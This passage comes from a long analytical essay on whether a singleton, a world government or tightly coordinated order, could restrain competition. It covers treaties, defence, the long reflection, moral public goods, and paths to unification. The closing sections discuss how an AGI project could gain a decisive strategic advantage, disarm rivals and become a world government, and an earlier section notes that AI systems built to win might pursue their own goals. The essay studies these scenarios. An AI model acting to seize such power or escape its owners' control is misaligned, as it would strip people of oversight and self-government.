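However, the fishers lived in a country with police and courts, which limited how far a quarrel could go. Rival states have no such protection, and a promise between them is unreliable if one side will later gain by breaking it. Assadi considers several technologies that might help. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might let a country prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without giving away where its missiles are. Governments could also place large deposits with a third party, which they would lose if they broke a treaty. This works only if the deposit is worth more than the gain from cheating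 and the cheat can't seize it back. Neither condition would hold for a state on the verge of conquering the world.

Rivals might even build robots together to enforce their agreements. But each side would have to be sure the other had not tampered with the design. A programming competition in 2015 showed how hard that could be. Entrants had to write software that appeared to check honestly whether an object was a nuclear weapon but secretly accepted fakes. Under a real treaty, a country could use such a program to get credit for dismantling weapons it still had. The winning program changed how much of the measurement it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass.

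Some writers expect AGI systems to coordinate almost perfectly by showing one another their code. Assadi is not convinced, because if these systems resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their own code no better than people understand their own brains. He thinks it is too early to be confident that technology will favour openness over deception.

Coordination would also be easier if people had less reason to fight. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi imagines two equally rich people, one of whom could attack the other with a 60 per cent chance of taking everything and a 40 per cent chance of dying. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, and *s* is the wealth at which life is no better than death, a person with wealth *w* gains by attacking only if 0.6 × ln(2*w*/*s*) > ln(*w*/*s*), which means *w* is less than about 2.8*s*. But an agent whose satisfaction rose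 in direct proportion to wealth would attack however rich it was, because 0.6 × 2*w* is more than *w*. Growing wealth would therefore make people as they are now less likely to attack, but it would not have that effect on Carlsmith's locusts.

Values might also converge, either because many political disputes turn out to be about facts or because careful reflection leads everyone to the same moral views. Assadi doubts that moral views would converge, and asks why there should be only one correct way to reflect.

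### Two treaties from 1987

Governments signed two arms and environmental treaties in late 1987, and only one is still in force. The Montreal Protocol restricted CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and the world has almost stopped producing CFCs. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's sites until 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

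The incentives were very different. American officials estimated in the 1980s that cutting CFCs would benefit their country far more than it cost, even if it acted alone. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, and richer countries paid poorer ones to switch. Members of the Montreal Protocol also stopped trading CFCs with countries outside it, so joining became more attractive as membership grew. Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code would spread in the same way.

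A hidden missile, by contrast, is useful because the other side has none. If one party cheated, the other could do little except complain or build the same weapon. China had never joined the treaty, so it could build as many of these missiles as it liked. American officials gave this as one reason for leaving.

Cheating on the Montreal Protocol was also fairly easy to detect, because CFCs mix into the air, which anyone can sample. Even so, scientists took until 2018 to report that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and until 2019 to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell.

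Whether such a delay matters depends on how fast the cheater gains. A country that gained half a percentage point of growth a year by cheating would be only 3 per cent richer after six years, and the others could still stop it. Uploads that doubled in number every week would multiply a thousandfold in ten weeks.

A permanent limit on competition would resemble the missile treaty more than the Montreal Protocol, because a country can replace a refrigerant but has no substitute for growing faster than its rivals. The limit would also have to survive new technologies and the rise of new powers, which the missile treaty failed to do for even 32 years. The two treaties show that independent powers can restrain themselves when they give up little by doing so, but they offer much less hope where the winner may gain lasting control over the loser.

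### Can defence replace agreement?

If defence were easy enough, groups could avoid competition without having to agree on anything. Assadi's example is the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced most hunter-gatherers elsewhere, but the sea protected the islanders from competition until ships could reach them. Some islanders still live by hunting and gathering, though the sea no longer protects them. India forbids outsiders to approach, so their way of life now depends on a stronger power's restraint.

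Assadi has no firm view on whether space would favour defence. Defenders might see an attacker coming from far away. But a small, fast projectile can badly damage a planet and come from any direction, and the victim may not know whom to punish. In the very long run, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies until none can attack another, though each group would still have to deal with competition inside it.

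Secure borders also don't divide up territory that nobody owns yet. Assadi points out that even if violence were impossible and whoever reached a star kept it for ever, selection could still favour those most obsessed with grabbing stars. Suppose two groups start with 100 stars each. One grows its holdings at a continuous rate of 1 per cent a year and the other at 2 per cent, until no free stars remain.

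| Stars in total | Years until all are taken | Slower group's stars | Slower group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | about 139 | 400 | 20% |
| 990,000 | about 460 | 9,900 | 1% |

The slower group keeps all its stars, and in the larger region it ends up with 99 times the resources it started with. Strong defence could therefore prevent the extinction of eudaemonic agents, but they would still lose nearly everything else they might have used.

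They could do better by copying Shulman's patient settlers, who grab territory as fast as anyone and use it later. Assadi counts this as a case of defensive advantage, because it depends on the settlers eventually being safe. They could also divide up the unclaimed stars in advance, but that would again require an agreement that everyone keeps.

### Decoupling deliberation from competition

Christiano has proposed a way to protect people's values while competition continues. He uses "deliberation" to mean working out what we want, learning from one another and settling disagreements. Competition interferes with deliberation because it rewards whatever beliefs and habits help people win. He suggests that two rivals, Alice and Bob, "decouple" the two. AI systems would earn money, fight and keep Alice and Bob safe, while they took as long as they liked to decide what to do with their winnings.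 Alice and Bob could instead stop competing until they had finished deliberating, but they would have to halt economic growth as well as war, since growth might give one of them an advantage.

This requires AI systems that do what their owners want. Otherwise the best systems for winning might pursue goals of their own, and their owners would lose control of the result. Even with obedient AI, persuasion would be a problem, because people need to talk to each other to think well, but talking also lets them manipulate each other. Alice might hurry to make herself smarter so that she could out-argue Bob, and Bob would then have to hurry too. Christiano has no clean solution to this. Alice and Bob could deliberate separately, but then they could not learn from each other.

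He also worries about losing the check that competition places on bad reasoning. A community that reasons badly usually loses influence to communities that understand the world better. If its AI systems protected its wealth however badly it reasoned, it could put enormous resources into projects that nobody really liked. Wei Dai is more worried. He suggests that today's standards of reasoning spread largely because societies conquered others or feared being conquered, and that people may not know how to reason well without such pressure.

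Decoupling needs no authority above Alice and Bob. It might preserve their values, but their AI systems could still use up resources competing, or lose to a rival that cares only about growth. It therefore protects people's values from competition better than it protects the resources they need to act on those values.

### The permanent alliance

Eudaemonic agents might also survive a war over resources by bargaining for a place in one of the permanent alliances Bostrom describes. Members would have to prove they could never change sides, perhaps by letting others scan their minds.

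Suppose two coalitions each have 45 per cent of all military strength and an uncommitted eudaemonic group has 10 per cent. Either coalition can win with the group's help, so each has reason to offer it a secure place after the war. The group couldn't rely on an ordinary promise, since the winners would no longer need its help. But if the winners had permanently bound themselves to keep the promise, the group would be safe. A group that joined the losing side or was too weak to matter would get nothing, and everyone might die if someone used a doomsday weapon.

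Even at peace, the alliance might not last if its members went on growing at different rates, because some might eventually become strong enough to overturn the agreement. To prevent this, the alliance would have to control selection among its members, as any other singleton would.

However, the war seems avoidable. If agents can bind themselves permanently, they can do so before anyone fights and avoid the losses of war. The technology that would make Bostrom's alliance stable would therefore also make a peaceful treaty among all the powers much easier to reach.

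### Mutual restraint without a ruler

In *Bounding Power*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney looks for security in an arrangement with no single ruler. *The Philadelphian system* (2009), the online edition of an article first printed in 1995, uses the word "negarchy" for an order between anarchy, where nobody is in charge, and hierarchy, where someone rules the rest. In a negarchy the parts restrain one another, which is meant to guard against both despotism at home and war between states.

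The article's main example is the American Union from its founding in 1787 until 1861. The constitution barred the states from making treaties and from keeping troops in peacetime without the consent of Congress. But the states kept their own militias, the federal army was small, and Congress, the president and the courts could obstruct one another, so it was hard for any one of them to dominate the rest. The Union kept the peace among its members for over seventy years. But it also protected slavery, and the conflict over slavery led to a civil war that left the federal government much stronger.

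Inoguchi (2008), in a review of Deudney's *Bounding Power*, explains that restraints on violence can be physical, such as a mountain range or a lack of advanced weapons, or deliberately built by people. As technology removes the physical restraints, people have to build political ones over a larger area. Deudney concludes that security in the nuclear age requires a "mutually restraining world government". Inoguchi objects that the book doesn't make clear how to get there, and asks how anyone would persuade nuclear states to give up their weapons without the violence and hierarchy that Deudney wants to avoid.

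In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig contrasts Deudney's position with a "Weberian" one, the view that only an authoritative world state can prevent nuclear war. The name comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined a state by its successful claim to a monopoly of legitimate violence. The two positions differ on who should hold the weapons and who can overrule whom. But both would put the whole world under one set of enforceable rules, so Deudney's union could itself be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

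### Is the claim true by definition?

Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could control evolution depends heavily on how broadly he uses the word. He counts "a stable alliance of leading powers" as a singleton, and even a self-enforcing moral code. To control selection permanently, an arrangement must stop every defector within reach and prevent new challengers from arising. An arrangement that can do this already has the first of the two powers in Bostrom's definition, the ability to prevent threats to its own supremacy. If that were enough to make it a singleton, the claim would be close to a tautology, because any treaty that worked would count as a singleton and any that failed would count as evidence that people need one.

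Assadi faces the same difficulty from the opposite direction. He separates world government from strong coordination but admits that the boundary between them may be fuzzy. The American states formed a loose confederation between 1781 and 1789, and he can't tell whether it was one state or many by Weber's definition. Bostrom uses "singleton" broadly enough that Assadi's first two conditions could both qualify, provided they were stable enough.

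The second power in Bostrom's definition is control over major features of the domain, such as taxation and territory. Including it makes the claim more substantive but harder to defend. A treaty that only limited how often uploads may copy themselves would lack general control over taxation or territory, yet it might remove the most dangerous form of competition. Bostrom would have to show that no such narrow treaty could last. He could argue that its inspectors would need access to every computer and enough force to defeat any state that refused them, so the treaty would end up with most of a government's powers. This argument is plausible for uploads, which anyone with enough hardware could copy in secret, but less so for activities that are easy to see from outside.

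Part of the claim holds however "singleton" is defined. If valued activities slow growth, a group of powers that restrains itself to protect those activities will not succeed for long unless the same restraint binds every rival that could overtake or conquer the group. One country's good laws would therefore not be enough, nor would a balance of power in which each state remains free to grow as fast as it can. This does not show that the world needs a central government, because the powers might bind one another directly. Even this part of the claim could be false if defence were strong enough and little unclaimed territory remained, since slower-growing agents could then keep most of what there was without anyone's agreement.

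## What could a coordinated civilisation do that a competing one could not?

A civilisation can move slowly when the same restraint binds every rival. Most of what coordination makes possible comes from this freedom to wait, or from the power to make everyone contribute to something at the same time.

### The wise-singleton threshold

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks how capable an agency would have to be to reach most of what is technically attainable, given plenty of time and no enemies. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online summary of a chapter of the book, a set of capabilities exceeds the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold" if a wise singleton with those capabilities could take over much of the accessible universe. A singleton here is an agency that is internally coordinated and has no opponents. It is wise if it is patient and careful about existential risks,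 which could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

The threshold appears to be low. Human intelligence would be enough, and so would some sets of skills that were strong in only a few narrow areas. An agency that lacks a technology can spend centuries inventing it, provided that no accident destroys the agency first and nobody else gets there sooner. An economy growing continuously at 0.1 per cent a year needs 10,000 years to become about 22,000 times as large, while one growing at 2 per cent needs only 500. A rival would probably overrun the slower economy, but without rivals it would reach the same size 9,500 years later.

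According to the summary, a coordinated civilisation could reach resources in space sufficient for 10<sup>85</sup> or more computational operations, the equivalent of 10<sup>58</sup> emulated human lives. On this reckoning, humans already have the intelligence and lack only patience and unity. But the definition assumes both, and they may be harder to acquire than any technology.

### Delay against risk

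Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many possible lives are lost when space colonisation is delayed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars by its estimate. With advanced technology, each star might power 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second, and a human brain performs roughly 10<sup>17</sup> or fewer. The region could therefore run 10<sup>13</sup> × 10<sup>42</sup> / 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>38</sup> minds at once. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay loses 10<sup>38</sup> possible lives, or about 10<sup>29</sup> a second. Even if only biological humans count, at ten billion per star, the loss is over ten trillion lives a second.

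Bostrom concludes from these figures that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speeding up progress, because a delay loses a small part of the future while extinction loses all of it. If *p* is the chance that humanity survives to settle space, *T* is the number of years for which the resources last and *D* is the length of a delay in years, the expected value is roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *D*/*T*). A delay that raises *p* by 0.01 is therefore worthwhile if *D*/*T* is less than 0.01/(*p* + 0.01). If the resources last a billion years and *p* is 0.99, the longest worthwhile delay is 10 million years. It is longer if *p* is lower or the resources last for several billion years. Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of over 10 million years.

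This conclusion depends on counting people who might never exist. On a "person-affecting" view, our obligations are mainly to people who are alive or will be. Extinction would then take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each of the six billion people living in 2003, a harm Bostrom considers similar in scale to poverty and disease. Some of those people might live long enough to share in the wealth of space, but only if the technology came quickly. Someone with this view has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the number of people who will die of old age before the technology arrives.

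The calculation also assumes that waiting is safe. If a civilisation has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying itself each year, a thousand-year wait would cancel a gain of one percentage point. One power among many can't make this trade, because its neighbours would settle the stars while it waited.

### Pacing a dangerous technology

Suppose two laboratories could each launch a powerful new machine today with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, or spend another year reducing the risk to 5 per cent. Neither would wait alone, for fear of falling behind, but a singleton could make both wait. On Bostrom's figures, reducing the risk by five percentage points would justify a delay of over 50 million years, far longer than the one year needed here.

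The delay would harm people who needed the technology during that year. The authority would also have to watch every laboratory and recognise when the machine was safe enough. Fear of a rival makes developers hurry, but it also stops them from waiting for ever, so an authority with no rival might extend the delay long after the danger had passed.

A large lead can sometimes let a competitor slow down without a singleton. Avi Parrack, in an October 2026 paper for the research organisation Forethought, argued that the United States could slow its most advanced AI research without falling behind China, because its real advantage was having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a head start of a few months. This kind of pacing can last only as long as the lead does.

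### Ways of life that slow growth

In the earlier example, a country that taxed its fastest-growing agents to protect eudaemonic ones fell steadily behind its untaxed rival. A singleton could impose the same tax with no rival to fall behind. If it grew by 4.5 per cent a year instead of 5, it would take about 556 years to reach the wealth it could otherwise have had in 500. Protecting eudaemonic life would therefore delay it by about 56 years, which is trivial by the standards of *Astronomical Waste*.

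The delay is longer if the protected activities are very inefficient, since halving the growth rate doubles the time needed to reach a given size. Somebody must also decide which ways of life deserve protection, and may leave out good ones that nobody has tried yet.

### Settling space slowly and by agreed shares

A singleton could divide up the stars before anyone left and forbid settlers to waste resources on speed, which would prevent a race that would use up the cosmic commons. No police craft could catch a settler who had already left, so Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes sending police on every probe.

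Under this scheme, every probe that leaves the solar system carries an artificial superintelligence, called a nightwatchman after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only keeps order. It is powerful enough to defeat anyone in the colony the probe founds, and it lets no further probe leave without a copy of itself. It enforces property rights and limits on racing, and stops attempts to destroy the universe or create astronomical amounts of suffering. Otherwise the colonists govern themselves. The nightwatchmen could also enforce bargains between colonies so far apart that news of a broken promise would take two million years to arrive. Together they would resemble a singleton without a capital, since each would be supreme in its own star system and all would apply the same code.

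The nightwatchmen would have to be extraordinarily reliable. With a billion galaxies of a million settled systems each, the expected number of failures stays below one only if each system's chance of failure is below one in 10<sup>15</sup>. Using many different designs would guard against a flaw shared by all the nightwatchmen, but would make it more likely that at least one is faulty.

Forethought accepts that the scheme would lock in a code that might be wrong, and that a nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial facility in its system. The surveillance could end once the universe's expansion had carried the galaxies out of one another's reach, because a disaster in one could no longer spread to the others. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without a guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. It also suggests holding back the probes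 until people have had time to decide what the code should be.

### The long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord makes such a pause part of a three-stage plan for humanity in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first reach "existential security", where existential risk is low and stays low. It would then enter the long reflection, a period for working out what is worth doing, and only then set about achieving its potential. People should be confident in the broad shape of their aims before each step that might be irreversible, such as genetically redesigning human biology, but they would not need to answer every moral question first.

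William MacAskill, another philosopher, introduced the idea of a long reflection in interviews in 2018. He imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and once suggested a million years. *The long reflection as the great stagnation*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him as saying humanity would by then have vast intelligence but would not yet move to the stars. On Bostrom's figures, 10,000 years of debate would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of permanently ruining the future by a thousandth of a percentage point.

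Competing powers couldn't hold such a pause, because any of them could gain by settling space or redesigning its citizens while the others were still thinking. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), Hanson argues that the authority needed to prevent this would be worse than anyone admits. Irreversible change is common, he says, because many small local choices push in the same direction and within a few decades add up to changes that could be undone only at enormous cost. Preventing such changes for centuries would require far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics.

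Hanson also argues that the pause would change the people doing the reflecting. They would grow used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could keep vetoing its end, and it might last for ever. He accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time.

Stocker adds in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that eliminating existential risk before the long reflection might require a global government or a dominant power. Establishing either is the kind of momentous choice that is supposed to wait until after the reflection.

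Ord wants much less authority than Hanson describes. He fears that a world with a single point of control could become totalitarian or lock in bad values, and guesses that security needs only the "bare minimum of internationally binding constraints". A defender of the reflection could also distinguish changes that are hard to reverse from those that are impossible to reverse. Cities could grow and religions could die out during the reflection, but nobody would be allowed to launch self-copying probes. An authority could enforce this ban by controlling launch sites, without controlling daily life. This answers much of the objection that the reflection would be stifling, but ordinary cultural change could still lead the debate to conclusions its founders would have hated.

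The veto is easier to deal with, because the founders could set a date on which the restrictions lapse unless a majority renews them. But then anyone eager to do something irreversible might wait for that date instead of joining the debate.

A shorter reflection would need less enforcement, and some writers now think AI could compress it into months. Stefan Torges, writing in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter in November 2026, thinks this confuses learning facts, which AI can greatly speed up, with what he calls "becoming", the process by which people change what they value, which AI can speed up much less. If an AI system reported that someone who reflected for long enough would come to value a particular crystalline structure above all else, that person still wouldn't value it now. They could let a simulation of their future self decide, but after the equivalent of thousands of years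 of thought, that self might seem alien to them.

If Torges is right, Hanson's objection can't be avoided just by waiting for better machines. The reflection can be short if people defer to AI, but changing their own minds would take a long one, which needs an authority that lasts. Even a long reflection may not be enough. *The Long (Self-)Correction* disputes the assumption that humans' main problem is a lack of time to think, and proposes that they work on correcting themselves.

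### Goods that everyone values a little

A moral public good, such as an end to poverty in distant countries, is something that many people want for moral reasons but nobody values enough to pay for alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Tom Davidson, MacAskill and Mia Taylor, argues that such goods could determine how well the far future goes.

In one thought experiment, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with "consensium", something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as the same amount of consensium, and cares almost nothing for simulations of anyone else. Acting separately, they all simulate themselves. If they all switch to consensium, each gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, and so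 is a thousand times better off.

A second example has 10 billion people and $100 trillion. Each person's satisfaction is

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>)*g*

where *x* is the dollars spent on that person's basic needs, *y* the dollars spent on their own simulations and *g* the total spent by anyone on consensium.

| Who decides | Basic needs | Self-simulations | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
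| One ruler who owns everything | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people without coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Someone acting alone gets 0.025 units from a dollar of self-simulation and 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> from a dollar of consensium. With coordination, each dollar a person gives up brings $10 billion of consensium, which is worth 0.05 units to them, and each person's satisfaction rises from 260 to 505. At these values, if fewer than five billion people coordinated, each would gain less from the consensium than from spending the dollar on self-simulation.

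The obstacle is free riding, as it was with the conservation fund. One stubborn person could block a contract that takes effect only if everybody signs. If only 90 per cent have to sign, almost nobody's signature makes the difference, so people have little reason to sign. In future someone might even modify their own mind so that they stop caring about the good and nobody asks them to pay. Forethought therefore favours taxation by elected governments. One world government could do this, but so could a fairly small number of governments, so the argument supports large-scale coordination more than a singleton.

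Taxation also forces people to pay for things they don't value, and a majority may want something worthless or harmful, such as the excessive punishment of wrongdoers. People also may not agree to fund what is most widely valued. Someone who values their nation's benefit a hundred times as much as consensium would rather pool money with a billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people.

The result also depends on the shape of people's preferences. Many people today seem to spend a fixed share of their income on moral causes, however much good each dollar does. If this continued, they would not spend more on consensium if it became cheaper.

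### What would a singleton choose?

The lone ruler in the table is a singleton but buys no consensium, because coordination lowers its price only when there are many people to share the cost. A world republic with the same powers could spend 99 per cent of its wealth on consensium.

A lone ruler might spend more on consensium than a population would if their preferences were different. Suppose one unit of resources fully satisfies a person's private wants. The ruler could then spend the rest on consensium, while a population of *N* people with the same preferences might first use *N* units on themselves. Forethought also mentions "evidential cooperation in large worlds". If the universe contains very many agents who reason alike, a ruler who spends resources on consensium has evidence that the others are doing the same, and may think the exchange worthwhile. But this argument would persuade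 only a ruler who accepted an unusual theory of decision-making.

A singleton could hold back a dangerous technology, but an impatient ruler might still launch it early. Suppose a ruler cares only about living to enjoy the future, and has a 2 per cent chance of dying each year until medicine can stop ageing. That ruler would delay the launch another year only if doing so lowered the risk of catastrophe by about two percentage points. A utilitarian using Bostrom's figures would wait over 20 million years for the same reduction.

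A world republic would not automatically choose well. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) doubt that everyone's values will converge on what is best. They find it more plausible that partial agreement combined with trade and compromise would lead to a very good future, but warn that threats and extortion could destroy the gains. A singleton could enforce the bargains and forbid the threats, but only if whoever controlled it wanted bargaining to continue.

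## How might a singleton arise, and how likely is it?

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He calls this an open question and gives no date, but thinks it "more likely true than not". His main historical evidence is that people have organised themselves into ever larger political units, from bands and chiefdoms to city-states, nation states and now international bodies.

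### The trend from bands to states

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro (1970), in *A Theory of the Origin of the State*, wrote that humans lived in independent bands or villages until perhaps 5000 BC. Villages then began to combine faster and faster, and the first state appeared around 4000 BC. Carneiro later estimated that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC. The political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, compares this with about 200 today. The number has therefore halved about every 260 years, and at that rate 200 states would become one in about 2,000 years.

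However, the number of states has recently gone up. The United Nations' *UN Member States on the Record* lists 51 founding members in 1945 and 193 members now. This exaggerates the increase, since some existing states did not join at the start, but most later members were former colonies that became independent as empires broke up.

Whether the trend continues also depends on its cause. In his last article, which Rozov quotes in a commentary on the theory, Carneiro attributed the growth of political units largely to wars of conquest. If he was right, the trend may stop where conquest would do the attacker more harm than good, as when the intended victim has nuclear weapons. The final merger into a world state would also differ from earlier ones, such as villages merging into a state, because no outside enemies would remain to give its members a reason to stay together.

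Powers have often combined against whichever of them came close to dominating the rest. Charles V, Philip II, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Germany under the Kaiser and Hitler all sought supremacy in Europe and failed after major wars. But such resistance sometimes fails. In 221 BC the state of Qin defeated the last of its rivals and unified China.

### Wendt's world state

Wendt defines a world state as an organisation with a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. It would not need a single army or leader, since national armies could enforce its decisions. But no member could leave, so it would probably count as a singleton.

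Wendt begins by arguing that states without a common ruler have to arm against one another. Each tries to gain a technological lead, so war becomes more destructive over time. He does not think this is enough to produce a world state, because nuclear powers may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty. States that distrust one another may also be unable to create an authority that they would all obey if it already existed.

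He therefore adds a "struggle for recognition", which he takes from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. Recognising people means accepting that they have legitimate standing and that one may not treat them however one likes. Wendt thinks people want recognition as much as they want physical safety, and that those who lack it will eventually fight for it.

The struggle passes through five stages. States begin as enemies with no rights against one another. When continued fighting seems pointless, they accept each other's sovereignty but still wage limited wars. As these become too costly, states learn to settle disputes peacefully, and then promise to defend one another against any aggressor. A state could still withdraw from this promise, so weaker states and individuals press for a world state with the authority to enforce it. Wendt guesses that it will emerge within 100 to 200 years, though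 his argument does not depend on the date.

The great powers have the least reason to join a world state, but Wendt expects them to change their minds as destructive weapons spread to weaker groups and smaller states unite into new rivals. He also thinks a world empire created by conquest would break up unless it recognised its subjects as equals. He sees decolonisation as evidence for his theory, because colonies were fighting for recognition and only peoples who have it can form a lasting union.

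This makes the theory hard to test, since both unification and fragmentation can count as evidence for it. Shannon (2005) replies in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* that the argument neglects human agency while also relying on it. E-International Relations' *The Paradox of Path Dependence* objects to any theory that history moves towards a fixed end, because early events can change which later outcomes are possible. Wendt's argument also assumes that people who want recognition will remain difficult to suppress. If surveillance made suppression easy, an unequal order might last, or the great powers might never need to share their authority.

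### International relations and the time of perils

In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper from the Swedish Institute for Futures Studies, Jebari and Adler (2025) also argue that lasting unification is likely. They are defending the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of human extinction is unusually high now but will fall permanently to a very low level within a few centuries. They cite Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of disaster over a thousand years would be 84 per cent, so humanity can expect a long future only if the risk falls.

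Jebari and Adler think a "world system of governance" could reduce it. This is a set of institutions that would settle disputes, make wars between states much less likely and help countries cooperate. They find support for its emergence in three schools of international relations:

- Realists hold that states compete for security because nobody rules over them. Some realists think nuclear weapons have made states so vulnerable that they will need to control these weapons jointly.
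- Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to strengthen one another until war becomes nearly impossible.
- Constructivists emphasise ideas such as honour and recognition. Wendt belongs to this school.

One estimate of how long unification might take is based on the growth of international institutions over the past 50 years and of world trade, which rose from about 25 per cent of global output in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022. On this estimate, if a world system is coming, it will probably take centuries rather than millennia. But trade also grew rapidly in the decades before 1914, and it did not prevent the First World War.

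John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, thinks world government is unachievable. He argues that international institutions serve the interests of powerful states, and that oceans make it too hard for any one state to conquer the world. Jebari and Adler leave the first objection for liberal theorists to answer. They answer the second by arguing that nuclear-powered fleets, long-range drones and equipment in space have made oceans less of a barrier. But a state that can reach a distant rival may still be unable to defeat it, especially if the rival can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

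The support from three schools is also weaker than it looks, because some members of each reject the conclusion and the schools disagree about how states behave. A world system of governance could be much looser than a singleton. Jebari and Adler would accept a voluntary union like the European Union, which might make war very rare but could not stop a member from leaving and rearming.

### Integration, catastrophe and shared values

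European integration shows how far independent states can unite without conquest. It began with a common authority over coal and steel, meant to make war between France and Germany "materially impossible". In 2003 Wendt thought the European Union was not far from meeting his requirements for a state on a regional scale. But its members have kept their own armies, and Britain left in 2020. Governments seem more willing to share control of trade than of their armed forces, which a singleton would need to control.

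A catastrophe might make states more willing to unite. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and suggests that a war fought with weapons of mass destruction could increase support for a singleton. But past disasters led only to organisations with limited powers. After 1945 the main victors gave themselves vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. In 1947 the political theorist James Burnham predicted that nuclear weapons would lead to either the destruction of civilisation or a world empire with a monopoly on them. Neither has happened. A catastrophe could also leave the survivors too poor or suspicious to build a common government.

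A singleton could also form if everyone came to share the same values. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in 1992 that liberal democracy satisfies human needs better than any other system and should therefore spread. China has since become much richer and more powerful without adopting it. Even if every country became a democracy, that would not be enough to create a singleton, because two of them could still want the same territory.

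### Conquest and decisive strategic advantage

Conquest would be faster than any of these, but Bostrom warns that trying to create a singleton by force could do great harm if the opponents were strong. An attacker would be much more likely to succeed with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough to let it dominate the world. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which also requires that the holder be able to keep its position indefinitely. It notes that some writers expect powerful AI to provide such an advantage by undermining nuclear deterrence.

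A country might gain this advantage without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers a period after AGI in which economic growth keeps getting faster. As a simple illustration, suppose a country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy. Country A starts with an output of 2 and grows by 10 per cent a year, while B starts with 1 and grows by 5 per cent. With continuous growth, A's output after *t* years is 1/(0.5 − 0.05*t*) and B's is 1/(1 − 0.05*t*). A's share of their combined output rises from two thirds to 75 per cent after 5 years and 99 per cent after 9.9 years.

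If both countries always grew at the same constant rate, their shares would never change. The example also assumes that B can't copy A's technology and that A doesn't run short of anything it needs. In the formula, A's output becomes infinite after ten years, so a real country's growth would have to slow at some point. Forethought concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world, but only if it tried hard to. It leaves aside whether other countries would intervene militarily.

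### The first AGI project as a world government

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a Forethought note by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how a research project could become a world government without intending to. They assume developers can make an AGI follow the goals they give it. Someone must then decide what those goals are and who can change them. The most obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would by default control the AGI and the systems it built.

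If AGI soon led to superintelligence, the board might control technology far more capable than any rival's. MacAskill and Hadshar speculate that the project could quickly automate over 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army and disarm other powers without bloodshed. It could also stop anyone else from building superintelligence and take control of resources in space. It might choose to share its power, but nobody else could force it to.

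Whether this could happen depends on the speed, scale and concentration of AI progress. If progress is fast, rivals have little time to respond. If it continues long enough, even a short lead could become a huge difference in ability. And if the project needs little outside help, suppliers and partners can't slow it down by refusing to cooperate. MacAskill and Hadshar say nobody yet knows how strongly these conditions will hold.

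They think a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government could monitor it and seize control. A government-led project would not face this check, but other countries could threaten to go to war or withhold chipmaking equipment unless it gave them access to its AI. A coalition would be harder to stop this way because it would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and could include the whole chip supply chain.

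*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that slow progress in robotics could prevent a leader from manufacturing decisive weapons quickly, and that extra computing power and data may bring diminishing returns. Rivals could also steal the leader's models, or sabotage or attack its facilities to avoid being dominated. These obstacles make a decisive lead less likely, but sabotage or an attack could lead to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even uncertainty about the balance of power could be destabilising.

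### A coalition with fixed votes

MacAskill and Hadshar draw only tentative conclusions about design. They claim only that the possibility of a world government makes certain features of an AGI project more desirable.

| Feature | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Governments lead the project | Company rules are not designed for political power, and a chief executive might become a dictator |
| Several countries take part | If one government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it |
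| The members are democracies | The United States would probably reject a global democracy |
| The arrangement is temporary | People could design a better one later, with help from AGI |
| Countries have fixed, weighted votes | No country could gain power by increasing its population |
| Outsiders receive benefits and guarantees | They would have less reason to steal the AI or attack the project |

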